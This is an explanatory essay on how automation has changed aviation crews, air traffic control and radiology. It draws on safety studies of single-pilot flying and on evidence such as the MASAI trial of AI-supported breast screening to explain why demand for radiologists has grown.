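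Reports of lesser incidents gave the unions better evidence. In a confidential NASA database, two-person crews appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported near-collisions they had seen in time to avoid, the third member had spotted the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, slightly more than a third, despite having a poor view. This doesn't show that the pilots would have missed the other aircraft. McLucas and colleagues gave the reports little weight because they were voluntary and unverified, and because crew size was often a guess. There was also no such difference in accidents or violations of the flying rules.

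They concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable, and that two-person crews were therefore "at least as safe". The second claim is stronger than the first, because a real difference can go undetected in sparse data.

The two-crew jets differed from the others in more than crew size. They were small twin-engine aircraft that flew short routes, and they were simpler to operate than most aircraft that carried an engineer. Many were also newer than the 707 and DC-8, although the 747 and DC-10 were newer still and had three-person crews. The 737 was a better comparison because it flew with both sizes of crew, and McLucas and colleagues found no significant difference between them. But airlines such as United and Aloha flew it in different conditions. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that two people can safely fly an aircraft designed for two. It does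 not justify removing the engineer from a 747 without also redesigning the cockpit to eliminate the engineer's panel.

### How the FAA measured workload

The legal minimum crew depended on workload. Under rule 25.1523, a manufacturer had to show that its proposed minimum crew was sufficient, given each person's workload, how easily the crew could reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying intended. An appendix listed factors to consider, including navigation, collision avoidance, and the number, urgency and complexity of the procedures, but it set no numerical limit on workload.

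Douglas relied partly on task and time-line analysis. Analysts list the actions a crew must perform in each phase of a flight, estimate how long each takes, and place them along a time-line to see whether they fit in the time available. For example, if the actions in one minute of an approach take a pilot 45 seconds, the pilot is busy for 75% of that minute. If a failure adds 20 seconds of work, the total is 65 seconds, and the pilot has to delay an action or hand it to the other pilot. Analysts then compare the results with those for an earlier aircraft that crews already fly safely, in this case the DC-9-50.

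ALPA had two good objections. Douglas used an average workload index, which can hide a peak. Nine quiet minutes and one minute with too much to do can still produce an acceptable average. The method also counted physical actions but not thinking. The DC-9-80's new digital flight guidance system required fewer visible actions, so the measured workload fell, but the pilots still had to monitor the system. Douglas conceded that the analysis missed mental workload.

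Douglas and the FAA supplemented the analysis with a "mini-airline". Their test pilots flew realistic routes for three days at a time, through busy airspace by day and night, with simulated equipment failures and a simulated incapacitated pilot. The pilots rated the workload, and all judged a crew of two safe. ALPA read the log sheets from the flights and found many errors, although the workload had never been high. It wanted ordinary airline pilots to fly difficult scenarios in a full simulator, in crews of two and crews of three.

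McLucas and colleagues rejected the comparison of crew sizes because training, experience and cockpit design all affect performance, and they doubted that any practical experiment could isolate the effect of one more person. They accepted some of ALPA's other criticisms and recommended involving airline pilots in certification and using simulators more. They found ALPA's own workload study weaker than Douglas's because it only counted duties, many of which crews performed on the ground with time to spare. Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) describes simulator tests in which airline crews faced surprise malfunctions. More than 200 customer pilots took part in the programme, which is much closer to what ALPA requested in 1980.

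### After the verdict

ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by the finding, and two pilots became the norm on new airliners. Existing three-person aircraft kept their engineers, so the role took decades to disappear. Frow recalls that the job effectively ended at British Airways when the airline grounded its three-crew 747s to save money after the attacks of 11 September 2001. FedEx flew 727s with engineers until 2013. It also converted DC-10s to a two-person cockpit, replacing the engineer's station with new equipment instead of having the pilots operate the old panel.

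The effect on individuals depended on how they had entered the job. At airlines such as Delta, the third seat was a junior pilot's first step towards becoming a captain, and removing the seat removed that step. Engineers who had trained as mechanics had no such route to promotion. Growth in air travel could create new jobs for pilots, but it would not bring back the engineers' jobs.

Flying did not become more dangerous overall. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, an ALPA article opposing single-pilot airliners, Freeze credits professional pilots with helping to bring about the safest period in commercial aviation. ALPA has an interest in that explanation, and collision-warning equipment, crew training and aircraft also changed after 1981. The other improvements more than made up for any harm from losing the engineer.

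## Why do airliners still carry two pilots, and why do people still control air traffic?

After the flight engineer's job disappeared, the second pilot's was the next cockpit job that technology might remove. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, and US rules require two on every airline flight. To change these rules, manufacturers would have to show that one pilot with better equipment is as safe as two, which they have not yet done. In air traffic control, software gives advice, but people still keep the aircraft apart.

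### One pilot in cruise, or one throughout

Manufacturers have approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about two proposals. Under extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would work during take-off and landing, but in cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be in the cockpit for the whole flight.

The cruise proposal is for long-haul flights, which often carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting. It could allow two pilots to manage a flight that now takes three. Pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls. European guidance allows one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under the proposal, a pilot would fly alone for shifts of 120 to 150 minutes.

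Most major aircraft manufacturers and avionics suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft, according to Harris's *Single-pilot airline operations* (2023). ATI, a British body that funds aerospace research, argues in *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021) that developing single-pilot cockpits would encourage useful technology regardless of how many pilots end up on board. The paper also cites a NASA director, Thomas Edwards, who asked whether one pilot was a logical step towards none. The US pilots' union ALPA says supporters of smaller crews promise lower costs, but argues that the safety risks far outweigh the benefits.

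The savings also depend on the rules that limit pilots' working hours. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found no sign that regulators would relax those limits for extended minimum-crew flights. They therefore expected no economic benefit for now, only the cost of new equipment, procedures and training. Before an airline could use fewer pilots, a regulator would have to allow one pilot to be alone in cruise and also accept that sleep during the flight lets two pilots work a longer day.

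### The study for EASA

Rutten, Zon and Roelen wrote the final report of a research project that EASA commissioned from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, with its German counterpart DLR. The researchers surveyed pilots, ran two simulator experiments and reviewed earlier studies. They then went through 25 situations, from a routine handover to an engine failure or a hijacking, and asked how each would differ if one pilot were asleep. They judged whether this would be as safe as today's two-pilot flying.

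Three of the second pilot's functions proved hard to replace: noticing that a colleague is unwell, taking over, and checking the other's decisions.

Two pilots watch each other throughout the flight. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues used this average as the standard for a monitoring system. The benchmark is old and approximate, but the alternatives fall far short of it. For example, if a member of the cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes and a pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long. A cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

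Automatic monitoring has other weaknesses. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Software can look for illogical control inputs, but a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long stretches of the cruise. Trains have long used a dead man's switch, which the driver must operate regularly to keep the train from braking. EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, another part of the project, notes that an incapacitated driver can keep such a switch activated, as happened with a foot pedal in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation.

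Tiredness may be the most common problem. The survey collected 6,645 complete responses in late 2023. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a type of incapacitation or impairment clearly enough to classify, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% mentioned stomach illness. Many had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. Airlines and unions distributed the survey, and pilots with strong views may have been more likely to answer, so the results are better evidence of which problems occur than of how often they occur.

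If the second pilot is asleep, taking over is slow because waking brings sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and poor thinking that earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. During most of the cruise there is time for this, but not if the cabin suddenly loses pressure. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. Rutten and colleagues were unsure that a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time.

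They also found no adequate replacement for cross-checking. A computer can check some predictable actions, such as whether the pilot is about to shut down the wrong engine, but it is much harder to automate a second opinion on whether to divert for a sick passenger. A pilot flying alone would have to check such decisions themselves, and the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also keep them from noticing it. A second pilot does not guarantee that mistakes are caught, as the crash of Air France 447 in 2009 showed.

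Toilet breaks were another concern. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits, about as long as the proposed shift. A pilot who could not wait until the shift ended would have to hand the aircraft to someone who had just woken up.

### Nine crews in an A350

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested the cruise proposal with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone until events forced a recall. The captains waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar and didn't sleep. When they came back, they were supposed to observe for the rest of a 15-minute recovery period, without acting or joining in decisions.

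In one scenario, a passenger on a flight to Buenos Aires felt dizzy, lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill. Meanwhile, weather closed the airport in Lisbon, the obvious place to land. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated on a flight to San Francisco, and a second failed when the captain returned.

Across the 18 runs, eight of the pilots flying alone diverted without waiting for the captain to return and complete the recovery period. In four of those cases, the crew chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. In their final report, Rutten and colleagues cite one such mistake, corrected only after the second pilot returned, as evidence that decisions made alone are vulnerable.

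In the fuller account of the experiment, however, one pilot chose an airport without realising that it had closed, then spotted the error himself while explaining the situation to the captain. The captain's return still mattered because it prompted the explanation. In another crew, the returning captain at first chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. Explaining a decision aloud seems to have been part of the protection against mistakes, and some of the pilots talked themselves through problems while alone.

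Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this triggered another warning. After the double hydraulic failure, three crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of their landing calculations. They concluded that no nearby runway was long enough, so they flew about an hour further to London, despite a warning to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether this was a mistake or a deliberate choice of a longer runway.

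Three of the pilots flying alone rated the mental demands of the hydraulic failures between 8 and 10 out of 10, while another gave ratings close to zero. Several said the A350's automation made the situation manageable and that an older Airbus would have been much harder. Captains often ignored the recovery rule, taking an active part too early in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic ones. This casts doubt on any safety case that relies on a captain waiting to step in during an emergency.

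The experiment could reveal hazards, but nine crews are too few to measure how common they are. None of the crews flew the scenarios with both pilots present throughout, and some of the same mistakes might have occurred in an ordinary two-pilot flight.

### Waking up to an engine fire

The other experiment involved real sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, wanted ten crews to fly twice each in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews, and each flew once. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. From 6:30 the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat.

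Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours of rest, and the engine fire started when the first officer had been awake for about an hour. For the other three crews, an airport closure ended the rest period early, and the fire started about four minutes after the first officer woke. The table gives the average time from the fire warning to each step.

| Step | First officer awake for about an hour (two crews) | First officer awake for about four minutes (three crews) |
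|---|---|---|
| Engine throttled back to idle | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The urgent steps took about as long in both groups. The last step took longer after a sudden awakening, mainly because of one crew, but it was not time-critical. These results are mildly encouraging for the proposal, but the first officers whose sleep was recorded woke from light sleep, which leaves people less groggy than deep sleep. The study also mainly measured speed, and sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed. One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work.

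The captains' fatigue may have been the bigger problem. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They couldn't have coffee or food, which would normally help, and they kept still to avoid waking their colleague. One captain suggested that in an emergency the exhausted pilot at the controls might be more dangerous than the one who had just woken up. No crew flew with both pilots awake throughout, so the experiment could not separate the effect of being alone from that of a very early start.

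### Why the answer was no

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety “can currently not be demonstrated”. They did not find that one pilot in cruise is more dangerous. Manufacturers said they were developing systems to monitor the pilot, reduce workload and help a returning colleague catch up, but did not share the details. The researchers therefore could not estimate how well the systems would work, and treated the gaps as unsolved.

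Much of the difference from 1981 comes from a shift in the burden of proof. A presidential task force approved two-person crews that year after finding no significant difference in their safety record, so uncertainty counted in favour of the smaller crew. In 2025 supporters of a smaller crew had to overcome that uncertainty, and they still have to argue from experiments and designs because no airline flights of the proposed kind exist to supply a comparable record.

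The report gives the contractors' opinion, and EASA disclaims responsibility for it and is not bound by it. EASA itself takes a similar view, stating that equivalent safety cannot be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits and within the limits of the research. Its rulemaking now concentrates on a "smart cockpit" that would monitor pilots' alertness and lighten their workload while two are still on board. Any later move to smaller crews would depend on data from those flights. The data would supply the evidence that the researchers lacked, although good results with two pilots would not prove that one could manage alone.

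Aviation journalist Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, called the outcome a change of heart at the agency, while EASA said it was in line with expectations. Pilots' representatives welcomed the result but warned in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* that it was not final. Medical specialists raised much the same concerns in Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), adding that existing data from long-haul flights with extra pilots cannot predict how alert a pilot will be after hours alone. Their paper is not fully independent support, since Ries Simons also worked on the EASA project.

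### The NASA comparison

*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes an earlier American experiment that did include ordinary two-pilot crews. NASA and the FAA tested 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-800 simulator on flights from Denver to Albuquerque. Some flew as a normal pair and some flew alone. In a third arrangement, one pilot rested behind a device that blocked sight and sound until the other called for help. The researchers introduced six kinds of trouble, including a fuel leak, unreliable airspeed readings and a rudder trim that moved by itself.

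Every crew landed safely, including the pilots flying alone. When something failed, however, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload, dropped tasks and skipped steps. Pairs used checklists more consistently and accurately and held the flight path better. They could also draw on more experience. A crew might remember a suitable airport nearby that pilots seldom use, or know a side effect of a failure that the checklist left out. Pilots made errors in all three arrangements, but made more when alone than when they could call on a resting colleague.

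The pilots rated flying alone unacceptable even when nothing went wrong. Concern for their jobs could have biased them, but the workload measurements supported their ratings. The safe landings show that one person can often cope with a serious failure in a cockpit designed for two. But a few dozen flights are too few to tell us much about the rare failures that determine airline safety. The simulator also had no new equipment to help a lone pilot, so the study provides a baseline for today's aircraft and doesn't rule out a future cockpit designed for one.

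### What one pilot throughout would require

An aircraft with nobody else to wake needs a different fallback. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, compare several:

- Another trained person on board, such as a flight attendant or an off-duty pilot travelling as a passenger. The airline would have to keep that person proficient and put one on every flight, which would use up part of the saving.
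- A pilot on the ground who helps one flight from start to finish. This needs as many pilots as today and makes communication between them harder.
- A pilot on the ground who watches several flights and helps whichever one has a problem.
- Automation that takes over the second pilot's work.

Sharing a ground pilot among several flights would save staff if emergencies rarely coincide. Suppose one person covers ten flights and each needs full attention 1% of the time. If the problems are independent, two or more flights will need help at once about 0.4% of the time. But a storm or a closed airport can affect many flights together, so the real figure could be much higher. The arrangement also relies on a radio link that is always available and nobody can hijack.

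If an airliner's only pilot collapsed near the ground, the collapse would have to be detected almost instantly, and the aircraft would then have to choose an airport and land by itself. Rutten and colleagues therefore conclude that single-pilot airliners would need to be able to fly almost fully autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. Some small aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot stops responding, but airliners cannot yet complete a whole flight autonomously.

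Between 1980 and 1989, US investigators recorded 32 incapacitated pilots on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely each time. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a lone pilot who faints briefly and recovers may never report it. Still, the airline figure is strong evidence that a second pilot is an effective backup.

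### Small jets and the Citation exemptions

Regulators allow one pilot in some small jets, including the HondaJet and the Pilatus PC-24, if the cockpit layout is approved and the jet has equipment such as a working autopilot. Rutten and colleagues point out that authorities accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. Regulators therefore cannot simply apply the rule for a six-seat jet to an airliner.

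Older models of the Cessna Citation normally require two pilots, but for years the FAA granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly them alone. In September 2026 it withdrew the exemptions, citing an accident rate about twice as high and widespread breaches of their conditions, and the industry objected.

The accident rate was per aircraft, not per flight hour, which makes it hard to interpret. Suppose single-pilot jets have two accidents a year per 1,000 aircraft and two-pilot jets have one. If each single-pilot jet flies 300 hours a year and each two-pilot jet flies 150, the risk per hour is the same. If the single-pilot jets fly fewer hours than the two-pilot jets, their risk per hour is more than double.

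Pilots' breaches of the conditions weaken the case that flying alone is itself to blame, since those pilots may have been careless in other ways. But a regulator has to judge an arrangement as people actually use it, and safeguards that many pilots ignore offer little protection. The episode is only indirect evidence about airliners, because airlines supervise their pilots much more closely than private owners supervise themselves.

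### Why people still separate aircraft

Air traffic control combines two kinds of work that differ in how much time they allow. Planning the flow of traffic means matching the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace, often hours ahead. Separation means keeping individual aircraft a safe distance apart, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in cruise.

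The FAA launched its SMART software in September 2026 and extended it nationally in November. SMART makes recommendations about traffic but does not separate aircraft. People decide whether to follow its recommendations, which puts it at about level 3 or 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The time available to correct a mistake is a good reason to draw the line there. A poor traffic plan may delay flights, but someone can usually revise it. But two airliners 45 nautical miles apart, flying towards each other at the same height and at 480 knots each, would reach the five-mile limit in two and a half minutes. If software were giving the instructions and failed, a controller would have to understand the situation and radio a correction within that time, possibly for several pairs of aircraft. A controller who had spent hours watching the software work might not manage it.

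Controllers and pilots also cross-check instructions. Pilots read each instruction back so that the controller can catch a misunderstanding, but this doesn't catch every error. Pilots in the A350 study gave the example of a crew that reads a new heading back correctly but enters a different one into the autopilot. In a two-pilot cockpit, the other pilot may notice; otherwise, the controller may see the aircraft turn the wrong way.

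Machines do have authority over separation in the last moments before a possible collision. Airliners carry a system that detects a nearby aircraft on a dangerous path and tells the pilots to climb or descend at once. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. The task is much narrower than a controller's, because the system only has to avoid an immediate collision and doesn't have to organise the traffic afterwards.

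Advisory software is unlikely to reduce the number of controllers much while each working position still needs a person. The FAA has been short of controllers for years, so any time saved may go towards relieving overstretched staff. The FAA could employ fewer controllers only if one controller could safely handle traffic that now needs two, and it then closed the second position.

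## Why has demand for radiologists grown while AI learned to read scans?

The work of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, looks much easier to automate than flying a plane or controlling air traffic. Most of it arrives as digital files, and a doctor can usually wait hours for a scan report, whereas pilots and controllers may have minutes to correct a mistake. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026).

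AI soon caught up with radiologists on some tasks. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) cites CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But the US and the UK both have more radiologists than they did when Hinton advised people to stop training them. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to become more efficient by working with AI. But his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only as a forecast about jobs, not about a single task.

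### Jobs, pay and training places

The number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology, a professional body. Yale researchers counted 38,306 radiologists in 2022, about 12% more than in 2010, according to *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* in Radiology Business. Because the population also grew, the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Both counts rose, but the first rose more over a shorter period, probably because the researchers counted radiologists differently.

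AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that training places grew by 33% over the years of the Yale study, faster than the profession itself. One reason for the gap is that more radiologists are leaving. According to the American College of Radiology, 1.1% left in 2014 and 2.5% in 2022. In a workforce of 38,000, 2.5% is about 950 people, nearly as many as start training each year.

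Hospitals have kept adding training places in diagnostic radiology, from 1,129 in 2022 to 1,208 in 2025 and 1,239 in 2026, according to match results published by AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. Applicants filled 98% of the 2026 places, so fear of AI has not visibly kept young doctors away. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, the US would now be missing around five years of graduates, or roughly 5,000 radiologists.

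The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* lists median pay for radiologists as $420,860 in 2025, more than for any other listed specialty except cardiologists and pediatric surgeons. News reports often quote a higher figure, such as the $571,000 average from a survey by the medical website Medscape. The bureau counts 28,700 radiologist jobs, fewer than the Yale study does, because the two classify doctors differently. It expects that number to grow by 3% by 2035, the same rate as for all occupations and slightly below the 4% for doctors in general.

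Official US vacancy figures are harder to find. RadBoard.io, a recruitment site, counted 7,469 active job advertisements in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The site has a commercial interest in recruitment, and advertisements are only a rough guide to the number of empty posts.

The UK has better data because every radiology department answers an annual survey. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* counts the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants, 4.3% more than a year earlier. The College estimates that the country needs another 2,313 radiologists, a shortfall of 32%, up from 29% in 2024. The shortfall is the gap between current staff and the number the College thinks safe care requires, not the number of advertised jobs. The College campaigns for more radiologists and has changed its method, so the trend in the shortfall is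 less certain than the staff count.

### Accuracy in new hospitals

Mousa attributes the growth in jobs partly to the software's weaknesses. Most radiology models detect one finding in one type of image, such as nodules on a chest CT scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a radiologist's daily work. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total but cover only a minority of US scans. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital outside the training data, where scanners and records may differ. Of the models whose developers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

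Software that does well in a trial can help much less in practice, as an older technology shows. In 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying radiologists extra to use software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of US mammograms. Yet in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Part of the problem may have been that radiologists trusted the software too much, as some experiments suggest.

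This history is a good reason to distrust benchmark scores, and it helps explain why hospitals don't let most models work alone. It can't explain why hospitals hire more radiologists, since software that doesn't work wouldn't change staffing. It also applies to some products less than others. In a large Swedish trial, newer software helped radiologists find more cancers during routine screening.

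### Insurance and payment rules

Law and insurance also keep radiologists involved. The US medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asks makers of assistive software to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market. Software that works without a doctor must also reject blurry images and any others it cannot handle safely. Mousa adds that malpractice policies now often cover only interpretations a licensed physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

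Medicare's payment rules have a similar effect. Under *Conditions for payment* (eCFR), the federal regulation on radiology services, Medicare pays for a physician's interpretation of an individual patient's scan, and only if there is a written report for the medical record. In teaching hospitals, a trainee may read the scan first. *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology* (Code of Federal Regulations) allows payment in that case if a non-trainee physician performs or reviews the interpretation.

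A doctor's signature on the report is evidence that a physician did the work, though people often describe the signature itself as the requirement. Noridian, a company that handles Medicare claims, asks hospitals in its checklist *Radiology Documentation Requirements* to show how their physicians' electronic signatures are created. Palmetto GBA, another Medicare contractor, explains in *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020) that a "review" without a complete written report does not qualify for separate payment.

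These rules determine who gets paid, but they do not forbid a machine from reading a scan. A hospital that let software report a scan on its own could not claim the physician's fee for it. But if AI allowed one radiologist to complete twice as many proper reports, Medicare would still pay for each one. The rules therefore keep a physician on every case, but they do not guarantee work for any particular number of physicians.

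AI has saved radiologists little time in the UK, where Medicare's rules don't apply. Three-quarters of UK departments use AI, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it to help interpret images, 13% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest said it had made no difference. One radiologist said that checking the software slowed reporting of stroke scans, because it was often wrong and the report then had to explain why. The survey covered a single year, and some tools may have been too new to save time. Still, payment rules can't be the main reason for results like these.

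### The rest of the job

Radiologists also do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and checking requests. The Royal College of Radiologists has a newer estimate of 48%, which includes reading scans alongside trainees.

Radiologists' other duties limit how many jobs AI could remove, but the loss could still be large. If software did all the reading while the number of scans and the other duties stayed the same, hospitals would need 36% fewer radiologist hours by the older estimate and 48% fewer by the newer one. Some radiologists do little except read scans. In the UK, 654 consultants work mainly for teleradiology companies, which report scans remotely for hospitals. They make up about a tenth of the profession, and their number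 has more than doubled in five years.

The other duties can also grow. UK consultants now spend about 6.4 hours a week preparing for and attending meetings where specialists discuss patients, up from 4 hours in 2015. A radiologist who saved an hour of reading scans could easily spend it on these meetings, although nothing suggests that AI caused the increase.

### More scans to read

The strongest part of Mousa's explanation is the growth in imaging. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Doctors got reports sooner and ordered more scans, and hospitals did not lay off radiologists. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Whole-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

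This looks like the elastic demand described earlier, where demand can rise when waits get shorter as well as when prices fall. But better scanners arrived in the same years, so digital images can't account for all of the growth. The example also doesn't prove that AI is having the same effect now. AI can create demand by making reports faster or cheaper only if it first saves a substantial amount of time, and most UK departments report no such saving.

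Recent growth in demand has other causes. In England, CT, MRI and other complex scans increased by 9% in the year to March 2025, while UK consultants increased by 4.3%. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes the rising demand to an ageing population, new screening programmes, guidelines that recommend more imaging, and doctors who are less willing to take risks. CT scans ordered by emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, though visits per person hardly changed. The College suspects some of these scans are unnecessary and replace a physical examination or a senior doctor's opinion.

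AI may have added to the demand for radiologists by helping some scanners produce images faster. Each of these machines can then examine more patients, which gives radiologists more scans to read. In the UK survey, more departments said that this use of AI had increased their workload than said it had reduced it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence of what happens when AI does save time. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in south-west Sweden tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The radiologists knew which group each woman was in,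 but the women did not.

Software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the images themselves. It added a special flag to examinations that scored above 9.8, and radiologists were told to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to analyse the examinations of 342 women, which then received standard double reading.

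The main question was whether AI-supported screening would miss more cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) answered it by counting interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

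| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
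| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the difference in detection was smaller and not statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become better at using the software.

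The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, though the table may suggest it did. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 11 fewer with AI, although screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared after two years or at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, as expected from early detection, but many were of the lowest grade. Longer follow-up would show how many women benefited.

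The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings over about 20 months, or roughly 29,000 a year. That is about the annual screening work of six radiologists who each read 5,000 mammograms. AI replaced the second reading in most cases, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, and for most radiologists screening is only part of the job. In a statement quoted by AJMC, a medical publisher, Gommers said that the results may justify using AI to relieve pressure on radiologists so that they can do other clinical work.

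The saving also depends on two radiologists normally reading each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, includes a Korean study in which only one radiologist read each mammogram. AI raised cancer detection there by 13.8%, but there was no second reading to remove. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial covered in the review, found that one radiologist with AI detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and that AI alone detected nearly as many. MASAI used one version of one AI program with one manufacturer's mammography machines, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so other screening programmes may get different results.

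### Software that drafts the report

Newer products try to do more of the reading by drafting the whole report. They describe the findings in the images, often with a conclusion for the doctor who ordered the scan. The radiologist checks the draft against the images, corrects it and signs it. A single product can therefore cover many findings instead of answering one question, which addresses one of Mousa's objections.

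In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designations to products of this kind from Aidoc and Harrison.ai. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and a faster review, but the company must still submit its evidence and obtain authorisation before selling the product in the US.

Early evidence that drafting reports with AI saves time is encouraging but limited. Only 11% of UK departments used AI to draft reports in 2025. Of these, 24% said it had reduced their workload, the highest share for any use of AI in the survey. Rad AI, a US company whose software writes only the conclusion of a report, estimates that its software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift.

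An AI-drafted report saves typing and dictation, but the radiologist still has to check the scan for abnormalities the draft leaves out, which takes much longer than only correcting the wording but is much safer.

### How much does the shortage explain?

The shortage of radiologists is a good explanation for the lack of layoffs. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that UK staff can do only 68% of the work that patients need. To close the gap at the current level of demand, AI would have to save 32% of their working time. Reporting takes up 48% of their time, so AI would have to cut reporting time by two-thirds. Even halving reporting time, which would be a much larger saving than any the survey found, would save only 24% of all working time and leave the UK about 10% short of radiologists.

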